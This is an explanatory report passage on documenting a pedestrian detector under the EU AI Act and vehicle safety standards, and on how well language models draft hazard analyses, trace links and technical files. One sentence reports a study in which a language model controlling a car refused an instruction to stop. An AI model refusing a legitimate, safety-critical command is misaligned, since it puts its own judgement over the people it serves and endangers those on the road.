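Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) may provide the contents of Annex IV in a simplified way. They have fewer than 250 staff and either up to €50 million in annual turnover or up to €43 million in total assets. In July 2026 lawmakers extended several such measures to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that companies otherwise face the rules for large enterprises as soon as they outgrow the SME category. The Future of Life Institute's guide to the amendments, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists simpler documentation for both groups among the main changes.

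Under Article 11, a small provider that wants to submit a shorter version of the technical documentation must use a form that the Commission is to create, rather than its own format. Notified bodies must accept that form. The Act sets no deadline for the form, so the provider should check that the Commission has issued it before planning to use it. Without the form, the provider has to prepare the full documentation.

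The form simplifies how a company presents the contents of Annex IV, but the file must still demonstrate compliance. A ten-person company may be able to describe its development process on one page, but it has to test the detector at night just as a larger company does.

Makers of products in Section A of Annex I may get a different kind of relief. Under the amended Article 2(13), as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit the matching AI Act duties there, including those in Articles 11, 17 and 18. A lift maker might therefore have a shorter file, but the crossing detector does not qualify because it is an Annex III system.

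### EN 18286 and the presumption of conformity

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which means authorities must assume that the provider meets the legal provisions the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. The first such standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, the final version of the quality management standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of technology rules.

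EN 18286 changes very little for the technical file, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything." The October 2025 draft ends with a table matching its clauses to the Act. The table covers all of Article 17(1) and also Article 72, on monitoring after sale, but only the first sentence of Article 11(1), which is about timing.

A company that follows the standard can therefore expect authorities to presume that it drew up a file before sale and keeps it current. The presumption does not cover whether the file contains what Annex IV requires or demonstrates compliance, even though the matching clause in the draft tells providers to write a file that demonstrates compliance. The published standard may differ from the draft, so a company should check the table in the version it buys before relying on it.

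Even Article 17 is only partly covered. The part on risk management is covered only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, which has no harmonised standard yet. Article 17(2), which lets providers scale their procedures to their size, is marked "Not covered", so a small company that scales down its procedures has to justify them itself.

There is also some legal doubt about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17 at all. As adopted in 2024, Article 40 gave high-risk systems that presumption for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which ends at Article 15, while Article 17 is in Section 3. A company that intends to rely on the standard for Article 17 should read the implementing decision and the current Article 40 as well as the table in the standard.

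### The standards still to come

The draft lists the other main standards the European bodies are preparing. The European Parliament reported on 21 October 2026 that all of them were still in development.

| Articles of the Act | Subject | Draft standard |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 |
| 10 | Quality and governance of data sets | prEN 18284 |
| 12 to 14 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 |
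| 15 | Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 |
| 15 | Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 |

None of these is for the rest of Article 11, so the company will probably never be able to cite one standard to claim that its file is good enough. Once the others are ready, it can follow them for the subjects they cover and list them under point 7, which would leave it less to justify on its own.

For now, the provider has to justify nearly everything. If it uses its own methods, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires the technical file to identify the legal requirements that no harmonised standard fully covers, explain the measures taken and include objective evidence that they work. For the detector's accuracy, the provider would have to defend the 99% figure, the choice of test video and how cases are counted. prEN 18281, a supporting standard on evaluating computer vision, might eventually settle some of this,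 but according to the draft, not all supporting standards will carry a presumption of conformity.

If the accuracy standard appears in autumn 2027, the company will have only weeks to apply it before the duties begin. Test results recorded before the standard appears will still be useful, though they may need to be reformatted.

### Who writes the standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but most companies would rather follow one than defend their own methods. The committees that decide what counts as adequate testing of a computer vision system, which belong to private organisations, therefore have a good deal of influence over what the law requires in practice.

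In September 2025, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry into how the Commission oversees this work. The inquiry followed a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025). CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* summarises the objections that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish participants' names or meeting minutes, and that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests.

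In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho thanked the Commission's president for the detailed response the Commission sent on 12 February 2026. On 27 November, six weeks after EN 18286 took effect, Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly in the following week.

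The complaint matters to providers as well as campaigners. When a standard sets a threshold or leaves out a test, knowing why would help a company that has to explain its own choice under point 2(b). Without minutes, the company can cite the standard but can't explain the reasoning behind it.

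## Tracing safety requirements under ISO 26262

The AI Act requires the company to give reasons for R-17 but does not prescribe how to derive a software requirement from a possible accident. ISO 26262 prescribes this for electrical and electronic systems in mass-produced road vehicles. The current second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions in these systems.

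ISO 26262 is voluntary, but a car maker that ignores it takes a legal risk. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that manufacturers in the EU are liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. Germany and some other countries make an exception if the manufacturer can prove that the state of technology at delivery made the defect impossible to notice or avoid. ISO 26262 is the usual reference for that state of technology.

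### The item and its hazards

The work starts with an item, which is a function of the whole vehicle and must include at least one sensor, one controller and one actuator. The item here is the emergency braking function, with its camera, detector, brake controller and brakes. The detector alone does not meet these requirements. The item definition describes what the function should do, its limits and what it connects to. Suppose the car maker specifies there that the function works at up to 90 km/h.

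The hazard analysis and risk assessment comes next. Analysts list possible malfunctions and place each one in a driving situation. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), a study of unmanned vehicles in a depot, applies four guide words to each function: loss, more than intended, less than intended, and intermittent. For emergency braking, these describe a car that doesn't brake for a pedestrian, brakes when nobody is there, brakes too gently, or brakes on and off. R-17 does not cover the "more than intended" case, known as ghost braking.

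The analysts then rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries);
- exposure, meaning how often the car is in that situation, from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently);
- controllability, meaning whether an average driver could avoid the harm, from C0 (generally yes) to C3 (difficult or impossible).

These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the work must be. The standard gives the levels in a table, but Schildbach adds up the three numbers as a shortcut. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. With a lower sum, or a zero on any scale, the event gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough.

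Ghost braking on a busy road could kill people in the car behind (S3), can happen on almost any trip (E4) and leaves the drivers little chance to react (C3). The sum is 10, so the grade is D. If the designers limited the braking force so that following drivers could usually avoid a crash, the controllability class would fall to C2 and the grade to C. Lowering the severity or exposure by one class instead would also reduce the grade to C.

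Suppose the analysts consider it rare for a pedestrian to step out in front of a driver who isn't already braking, and rate that situation E2. A failure to brake then gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B. A false alarm would get stricter treatment than a missed pedestrian, because the function is only a backup for the driver. A driverless car has no driver to back up, so a missed pedestrian would probably get ASIL D as well.

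Each rating is a judgement, although the German car industry association publishes standard values for exposure. An "E2" in the analysis is therefore hard to check without the reason for it, and readers need that reason because a rating one class too low lowers the grade of everything that follows.

### What the grade changes

Every hazardous event with an ASIL gets a safety goal, a top-level safety requirement on the item. For ghost braking, the goal might be that the car shall not brake hard unless someone or something is in its path. Requirements derived from a goal inherit its ASIL.

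The ASIL determines which engineering methods the standard recommends. For software error handling at ASIL C, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a system keeps working with reduced functions after an error. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy. The ASIL also affects safety analysis, according to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026). Engineers may have to work upwards from a known cause, such as a loose camera cable, as well as downwards from a known effect, such as ghost braking.

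Hardware has numerical targets, which Schildbach gives as 10 dangerous random failures per billion hours for ASIL D and 100 for ASIL B and C. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, the ASIL D target allows four such failures a year across the fleet.

Designers can lower the ASIL of individual parts by using two redundant parts that are sufficiently independent. For example, the car might brake only when the camera and a radar both report an obstacle, which prevents a false alarm from one sensor from triggering the brakes. But if either one misses a real pedestrian, the car won't brake. The trail should show that somebody considered this risk, and that the camera and radar don't share a weakness such as a single power supply.

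### From the safety goal to the test

The chain for a missed pedestrian could look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | H-2: A pedestrian steps out and the car does not brake. |
| Safety goal (ASIL B) | G-2: The car shall brake in time for a pedestrian in its path, at up to 90 km/h. |
| Functional safety requirement | F-4: The function shall recognise a pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. |
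| Technical safety requirement | T-9: The camera unit shall send the brake controller the position of pedestrians up to 40 m ahead. |
| Software safety requirement | R-17 |
| Verification | V-31: daytime test; V-32: night test |

A functional requirement describes what must happen without specifying the technology, and a technical requirement assigns that to particular components. Other branches of the chain deal with faults. If the camera fails, the function might have to detect the failure, warn the driver and switch itself off. Schildbach points out that ISO 26262 tends to assume that switching off is safe. That assumption is reasonable while a person is driving, but not in a driverless car at speed.

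Each item needs links in both directions. A reader can follow them down from H-2 to see whether the company dealt with the hazard and tested the result, or up from R-17 to find out why the requirement exists and where its ASIL comes from.

If H-2 has no safety goal, the company may have overlooked a danger it had already identified. If R-17 has no test, nobody knows whether the detector meets it. A requirement with no parent may be left over from an old design, or it may address a hazard that nobody wrote down, so deleting it would be risky. Behind any of these gaps, the work may have been done and only the link forgotten, so an auditor should look for the missing item before concluding that it doesn't exist.

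Missing links can also produce a wrong grade. Suppose R-22 requires the detector to identify a frozen camera image. A frozen image can hide a new pedestrian or show one who has already left, so R-22 serves both the missed-pedestrian goal (B) and the ghost-braking goal (D). A requirement with several parents takes the highest of their grades, here D. Without the link to the ghost-braking goal, the database would show B, and the engineers would do less rigorous work than the standard requires.

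A complete chain can still contain the stopping-distance mistake, since G-2 covers 90 km/h while T-9 and R-17 end at 40 m. A reviewer can follow the links to find both numbers, but still has to calculate the stopping distance at 90 km/h and compare it with 40 m.

The mistake is easy to make because the chain spans two companies. The car maker knows the vehicle and analyses its hazards, while the detector company writes R-17. The detector company may have developed the detector before it had a customer, using assumed requirements. ISO 26262 allows this for a "safety element out of context". If the company assumed a top speed of 80 km/h, the car would need about 38 m to stop, and 40 m would be enough. The detector's safety manual should state this assumption, and the car maker has to compare it with the actual vehicle.

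### The supporting processes in Part 8

Part 8 of the standard covers the processes that maintain such a chain. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the catalogue entry for a working draft of the next edition of Part 8, lists safety requirements management, configuration management, change management, verification, documentation and the interfaces between companies that develop a product together. It also lists confidence in software tools, which matters for drafting tools.

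Suppose the car maker notices the stopping-distance problem and asks for detection at 50 m. Under requirements management, R-17 keeps its identifier, its ASIL and its links while the engineers rewrite it. Under change management, someone first records who wants the change and why, and works out what else the change affects. Here it affects T-9, both tests, the safety manual and perhaps the camera, which may not have enough resolution to show a child at 50 m.

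Configuration management records which versions belong together. The 50 m requirement, the retrained model and the new night test form one set, called a baseline, and the old versions form another. This keeps a report on the old detector from being paired with the new requirement.

Verification starts before there is anything to test, for example when a reviewer asks whether "cases" in R-17 means frames or crossings. Documentation management makes sure people can find each document, identify its version and see whether it is a draft or approved.

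Under ISO 26262, the unit of evidence is the work product, the documented result of one of the standard's activities. Examples are the hazard analysis, the software requirements specification that contains R-17, and the report on the night test. Trace links connect individual requirements and tests, but people usually review, approve and archive whole work products.

Each part of the standard has an annex that lists the work products and their prerequisites, so an auditor can check the order of the work. The hazard analysis should exist before the requirements derived from it. Later revisions are normal, but if the first version of the analysis is dated a week after the detector's night test, somebody probably wrote it to fit the finished detector.

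### Why a learned detector strains the chain

In ordinary software, a programmer can point to the code that implements a requirement. If the controller must brake when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away, the program will contain a comparison with 1.5 that a reviewer can read. No line of code implements R-17 in this way. Borg and colleagues used a neural network that divides each image into a grid and, for each cell, predicts boxes around possible objects, each with a confidence score. These predictions depend on a very large number of values set during training, none of which stands for "40 m" or "night".

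The links from R-17 therefore have to lead to the training data, the trained model as a whole and its tests. Under AMLAS, the guide that Borg and colleagues followed, a team derives data requirements from the safety requirements. The team then assembles separate data sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and the verification data must not have influenced the training. For R-17, one data requirement might be that the data include pedestrians at all distances from 5 to 40 m, by day and night.

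A link to training data is weaker evidence than a link to code. A reviewer can tell what the brake controller will do by reading the comparison with 1.5, but counting 10,000 night images shows only that the detector had a chance to learn from them. The safety argument therefore has to depend much more on test results. This fits poorly with the standard's approach to software, which, as Schildbach explains, relies on a careful development process because testing alone cannot show that software is good enough.

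It is also harder to tell which requirements a change affects. A programmer who edits one comparison in code can usually say which ones the edit affects. Retraining the detector to work better at night can change any of its internal values and make it worse by day, so the company has to treat every requirement on the detector as affected and repeat the tests.

The 99% in R-17 raises a different problem. ISO 26262 does not address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. It defines a malfunction as a departure from the design intent, and in R-17 that intent allows the detector to miss one pedestrian in a hundred, so such a miss falls outside the standard.

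If a car relies on the detector to find a pedestrian once every 100 hours, a 1% miss rate means one miss every 10,000 hours, or 100,000 per billion hours. The hardware target at ASIL B is 100 per billion hours. The comparison is rough, since a driver will often brake anyway, but a company could spend a great deal on reliable electronics without reducing the larger risk of missed pedestrians.

### ISO 21448: harm without a fault

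ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the intended function itself, including those caused by inadequate sensors and algorithms. It applies in particular to emergency intervention systems, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), so it fits the braking function well. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver paying less attention because the car can brake by itself, but not deliberate attacks.

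The process centres on triggering conditions, the circumstances in which a working system behaves dangerously. For example, the glare of oncoming headlights on a wet road might hide a pedestrian in dark clothes from the detector. If the detector's response is unacceptable, the company has to change the function, perhaps by adding an infrared camera, and update the requirements. It then tests the dangerous scenarios it knows about and looks for others. It adds any it finds to the known scenarios and repeats the process until the remaining risk is small enough.

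This means that a requirement can also have a triggering condition as its parent. A new requirement on glare, for example, would link up to the triggering condition and down to a test on a wet road at night, even though the chain contains no malfunction.

It is difficult to know when to stop looking for weaknesses. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, considers it practically impossible to identify every weakness and every condition that triggers it. It adds that ISO 26262 has a way to judge the remaining risk from faults, but that estimating the risk from an inadequate function still needs research. *Risk Management Core* (2023) found that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. The company can therefore use ISO 21448 to find out why 99% may be too low, but the standard doesn't provide a better figure.

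### ISO/PAS 8800: the data and the argument

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers still use the older standards to analyze hazards and assign safety requirements, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies once they assign a safety requirement to an AI component.

Its main addition to the chain concerns data. It treats a dataset much like an engineered part, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification and maintenance. For the detector, the shortage of night video would be recorded as a finding in the dataset's safety analysis and linked to R-17. Other chapters cover performance measures and their thresholds, safety analysis based on test results, and the approval of retrained models. One annex covers the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning,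 and another covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, which is the problem of the missing line of code.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't set an acceptable error rate either. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too much and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements to guarantee a low enough risk. Each project instead has to make its own assurance argument, the AI part of a safety case. The data chapter should make that argument easier to check.

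The specification is also useful for the crossing. It covers only the development of AI inside vehicles, but ISO lets developers of systems outside the vehicle that affect its safety use it as a reference where their own field has no guidance. It gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so it offers little help in judging the drafting tool.

Tracing data works best when the company collected the data itself. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined proposals to let general-purpose language models control cars. They tested four models on 30 spoken commands, and some took many seconds to respond, while one refused an instruction to stop. They point out that a car maker has almost no control over how such a model was trained, so it can't follow the usual practice of tracing a learned component back to its data. The company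 would face the same problem if it bought a vision model trained on images from across the web and built its detector on that.

### The third edition of ISO 26262

ISO is working on a third edition of ISO 26262. Comments on the second working draft of Part 8 closed on 3 March 2026. In its *Automotive Standards Update*, Omnex, which sells courses on these standards, expects a draft for formal voting at the end of 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028.

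It is still unclear whether the new edition will cover AI in much detail. The scope of the draft Part 8 doesn't mention AI or machine learning, and it still excludes nominal performance. Omnex lists machine learning validation, including training data and changes in a network's behaviour over time, among the gaps the committees should address, but does not report that they have agreed to do so. For now it seems safer to plan on using ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262, though ISO has marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision too.

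The draft exempts systems already under development when it appears. A company working on its detector in 2026 should therefore follow the 2018 edition rather than wait.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all the driving while active. The rules don't cover assisted driving, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they don't apply to ordinary emergency braking in a car with a human driver. They would matter to the company if it sold the detector to a robotaxi maker.

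The forum adopted the rules under two treaties. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, does not require this. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but the version under the 1958 agreement is still formally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

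Manufacturers will need an auditable safety management system that covers the product's whole life. They will also have to submit a safety case, show that their simulations and other test environments are credible, monitor vehicles on the road and report serious events. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the overall standard is that of a competent and careful human driver.

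Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft under the 1998 agreement sets only qualitative requirements, for example that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The draft has no figure like the 99% in R-17. This leaves room for different technologies, but an authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument instead of reading off a test result.

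The draft guidance on the rules suggests some of what a good argument needs. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed text on test coverage, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a tracker of vehicle regulation. Under the proposal, manufacturers could assess coverage by operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, but none of these would be enough by itself. For instance, a robotaxi maker could not rely on a million simulated night crossings if every simulated pedestrian walked at the same speed.

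### Reusing the work for the technical file

Article 11 does not apply directly to the detector in a car, but the company needs a technical file for the crossing version and will want to reuse its existing documentation. Kelly and colleagues match Article 11 to a single quality, traceability, which is the main strength of ISO 26262 records. They also warn that existing vehicle standards lack AI-specific rules on transparency and human oversight.

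A match in the table below means the work product is a good starting point for that part of the file. The company would still have to adapt it, since the crossing has different hazards and no driver to take over. "None" marks work products and points of Annex IV that have no counterpart.

| ISO 26262 work product | Point of Annex IV | What the company has to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| Item definition | 1 | The crossing's equipment and the instructions for use |
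| Hazard analysis and safety goals | 5 | Hazards at the crossing, harm without a malfunction, and risks to fundamental rights |
| Functional and technical safety concepts | 2(b), 2(c) | Reasons, assumptions and trade-offs, if the concepts leave them out |
| Software requirements and architecture | 2(b), 2(c) | What the model optimises and the computing power used to train it |
| Verification plans and reports | 2(g) | Signatures, test logs and possible discriminatory effects |
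| Software tool evaluation | 2(a), in part | How the company used each tool |
| Configuration and change records | 1, 6 | Changes in behaviour after retraining |
| Field monitoring plan | 9, in part | Information from road operators |
| ASIL of each requirement | None | Useful as background to point 5 |
| Hardware failure-rate analysis | None | Can support the discussion of risks in point 5 |
| Agreement between car maker and supplier | None | Separate supplier agreements under Article 25(4) |
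| Independent confirmation reviews | None | Can support the company's quality records |
| Safety case | None as a whole | Its arguments can support points 3, 4 and 5 |
| None | 2(d): training data | Dataset records under ISO/PAS 8800 |
| None | 2(e): human oversight | An assessment of how operators can supervise the detector |
| None | 2(f): changes planned in advance | Retraining plans, which ISO/PAS 8800 can help with |
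| None | 2(h): cybersecurity | Records from separate security work |
| None | 3: accuracy, including for particular groups | Test results for wheelchair users, children and others |
| None | 4: why the performance measures are suitable | An argument for the 99% and for how to count cases |
| None | 7: standards applied | A list of harmonised standards, or the company's own solutions |
| None | 8: EU declaration of conformity | The signed declaration |

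## Drafting requirements and documents with AI: errors and human review

Adapting the car's documents for the crossing means rewriting a lot of hazards, requirements and explanations, and many companies would give that work to a drafting tool. How far they can trust the result depends on the task. Language models are good at naming who could get hurt but much worse at grading the risk, and they seem better at checking a trace link than at finding a missing one.

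### Hazard analyses and safety requirements

In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, on hazard analyses from real car projects. Certified safety engineers had produced the 3,000 original analyses, all about one malfunction, in which a car applies drive force when it shouldn't. For 1,000 of these cases, each model received the driving situation and three solved examples, then had to describe the hazard, rate severity, exposure and controllability, and write a safety goal.

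Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written answers from 0 to 1 by comparing them with the engineers' versions. Certified engineers also rated 180 of the answers, and their ratings closely matched the model's scores.

| Task | Best result from any model |
|---|---|
| Naming the people at risk | 1.000 out of 1 |
| Explaining how the malfunction leads to an accident | 0.200 out of 1 |
| Writing the safety goal | 0.557 out of 1 |
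| Choosing the ASIL | 53.3% correct |

Even 53.3% overstates the models' ability, because many of the cases have no ASIL and a model can do fairly well by giving that answer often. On macro-F1, which gives every grade equal weight, no model scored above 0.261 out of 1. The hazard descriptions' score of 0.2 means that they usually differed greatly from the engineers' account of the accident, although Wu and colleagues call them plausible and readers may well agree.

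The most dangerous mistake is to give a hazard no ASIL when it needs one, because that loosens the safety requirements for all the later work. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had graded A, B or C. When the prompt also told them to write out their reasoning first, which gives a reviewer more explanation to read, the figure rose to 41.0%.

Models also rated hazards too high. In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 m ahead of a car that was already slowing from 40 km/h. The engineers thought most drivers could avoid a collision and chose C1, which with S3 and E4 adds up to 8, or ASIL B. The model gave the same S and E ratings but chose C3, which raised the total to 10, or ASIL D, two grades too high.

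Wu and colleagues also wrote a few fixed rules for comparison, such as choosing S3 whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The rules did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, and better than 5 of them on the ASIL.

Earlier studies of hazard analysis were smaller and used older models. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT analyse an automatic emergency brake and concluded that its analysis might be inadequate without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in the analyses that both ChatGPT and Gemini produced on their own.

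There is less evidence on the requirements further down the chain, such as F-4 and T-9. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared AI-written safety goals and functional safety requirements with the work of experienced engineers, but used case studies rather than a large sample.

### Trace links

Published accuracy figures for trace links vary widely, partly because they measure different tasks. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites an automotive tool by Niu and colleagues that was 98.87% accurate at validating links between requirements on industrial data. Validating a link means judging a pair already proposed, while finding missing links means picking the right pairs out of thousands.

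Huang, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Requirements Traceability Link Recovery in Industrial Settings*, tried the harder task on three sets of Japanese requirements from one industrial system. Their tool first selects the lower-level requirements that look most similar to a given high-level one, then uses a language model to classify each pair as linked or not. If the first step misses the right requirement, it is never passed to the model.

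The tool scored 0.310 on F1, a measure that combines the share of proposed links that are correct with the share of true links found. If those two shares were equal, 69% of the proposed links would be wrong and the tool would miss 69% of the true ones. An earlier text-only method scored 0.114 on the same data, mainly because 110 of the 171 true links in the test involved a picture, such as a diagram or a table saved as an image.

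Huang and colleagues also had the model output its confidence in each link, so that engineers could discard the doubtful ones. This removed false links but also some true ones. *TraceLLM* (2026) notes that a missed link can do as much harm as a false one, or more, because engineers may then overlook a change or leave a requirement untested. It describes automated tracing as not yet good enough to use in large systems without critical review.

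These results concern links between requirements. Linking R-17 to its night test, V-32, may be easier if the test report names the requirement, or harder if the report contains only a file name and a column of numbers.

### AI Act technical files

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could find the gaps in a technical file. They wrote two incomplete files, one for a credit approval system and one for a medical cost estimator. They then turned a draft of the AI Act into 65 questions about each file, such as whether it included installation instructions. The files lacked answers to 67 of the 130 questions.

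The study compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DoXpert, a tool that finds the most relevant paragraphs in the file and has GPT-4 answer from those alone. The models date from June 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Gaps found, out of 67 | False alarms, out of 63 answers that were present |
|---|---|---|
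| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 58 | 30 |
| DoXpert | 48 | 4 |

GPT-3.5 approved almost everything. It rated the installation instructions as well covered, although "not explicitly mentioned". DoXpert had the best overall accuracy, at 82% and 83% for the two files, while GPT-4 alone reached 69% and 71%. But DoXpert missed 19 gaps, and GPT-4 missed only 9. A company concerned mainly about omissions might prefer GPT-4, if someone has time to review the false alarms.

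The researchers then filled the gaps and asked three legal experts to assess the finished files. The experts disagreed on 22% of the questions for one file and 32% for the other. DoXpert matched the majority on 97% and 85% of the questions, only slightly better than the 94% and 82% that a tool would have achieved by answering "yes" every time.

*TERE4AI* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues) presents a tool that uses GPT-5.2 to write requirements from the EU AI Act. For a hospital triage system, it produced 57 requirements, with at least one for each applicable article. This coverage doesn't show that the requirements are correct, and the team has yet to evaluate their quality.

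Some of the published references to the Act are wrong. One sample requirement, on detecting bias in data, cites points (f) and (g) of Article 10(5), but in the Act as adopted in 2024 the relevant points are in Article 10(2). The paper also cites point 5(a) of Annex III for both job promotions and hospital triage, but promotions fall under point 4 and triage under point 5(d). An earlier version of the tool had also produced inaccurate citations, so the team replaced its search with a structured database of the Act.

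### Which errors a reader can see

A wrong clause number is embarrassing but fairly harmless, because anyone can look it up. Other errors take more work to find.

| Error | Example from the detector | How a reader can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source or clause | A requirement cites "Annex III, point 12", but the annex has eight points | Look it up |
| False trace link | R-17 links to a test of the camera's power use at night | Read both items |
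| Plausible but wrong threshold | 40 m, when the car needs more than 46 m to stop | Redo the calculation |
| Lost qualifier | "By day" without "and night" | Compare the text with its source |
| Omission | No limit on false alarms | Work out independently what should be there |

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) lists invented sources among the familiar failures of AI tools for hazard analysis, along with constraints too vague to test. False links between two requirements are harder to notice when both use the same words. Huang and colleagues point out that requirements can share a screen or technical terms and still specify different behaviour.

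A reader might question a wrong threshold because the number is on the page, but a sentence that has lost a qualifier still reads well. In one SAFARI case, engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle that had been 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and left out the distance. The slope and the distance both affect whether the driver can stop in time. The scenario printed with the example gives the distance but not the slope, so the model may have left out the slope because it was missing from the input.

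### Why omissions are hardest to catch

A reviewer can check the statements in a draft line by line and knows when they have finished, but a search for omissions has no natural end and no obvious starting point in the text.

The draft can also make the search harder. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that engineers who start by reading an AI-written hazard analysis tend to think within its categories. If the draft for the detector lists a dirty lens, a loose cable and a frozen image, a reviewer may well add a cracked lens, which is another camera fault, but miss headlight glare on a wet road, where nothing is broken.

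Siddique adds that checking the draft leaves less time to look for gaps, and estimates that checking takes 60 to 70% of engineers' effort. An engineer who thinks of a new hazard may drop it because the AI didn't mention it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole analysis. The argument is theoretical and the percentages are not measurements, but each effect is plausible in an ordinary project.

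Researchers have trouble measuring omissions too. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) reports how many of a model's top five suggested trace links were correct, but not how many true links it missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. SAFARI gives the model the malfunction at the start, so it can't measure how often a model would overlook that malfunction. A tool's published error rate may therefore leave out the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

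### What happens to the reviewers

People can do worse with AI help than without it. Siddique cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI scored 19 percentage points lower than those without it. The task was business analysis, so the result may not carry over to engineers checking a safety document. An experiment with known errors planted in drafted requirements would be much more useful here.

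The evidence on workload is better, although it comes from computer code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output as approved code changes per engineer and reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of the changes were labelled as AI-written.

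Each reviewer's load also doubled. Within months, automated tools were reviewing more changes than people were, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and the number of fixes after approval did not rise.

This could mean that the AI-written code was no worse, or that the automated reviewers made up for the human ones. It could also mean that some defects were still undetected, since developers only reverse a change after somebody notices a problem. A defective requirement, such as R-17 without "and night", can go unnoticed for longer than defective code, which may crash or fail a test on the first day.

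Other studies of code review also suggest a heavier load. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 survey respondents reported having more changes to review since AI-written changes became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people in open-source AI projects reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may have caused it.

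Having AI do the review as well may not help much. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that developers who did this solved the volume problem.

### How many errors survive a review

Suppose a drafting tool writes 1,000 requirements and 50 of them (5%) are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors finds 40 and misses 10.

A second reviewer with the same skill would find 8 of those 10 errors and leave 2, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. If they miss the same errors, all 10 remain.

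The true figure is probably in between. The 10 remaining errors already got past a careful reader, so they are likely to be harder to find than average. If the second reviewer catches 40% of them, 6 remain. Two engineers from the same team who read the same draft will probably miss many of the same errors. A brake engineer who has never seen the draft is more likely to ask whether 40 m is enough.

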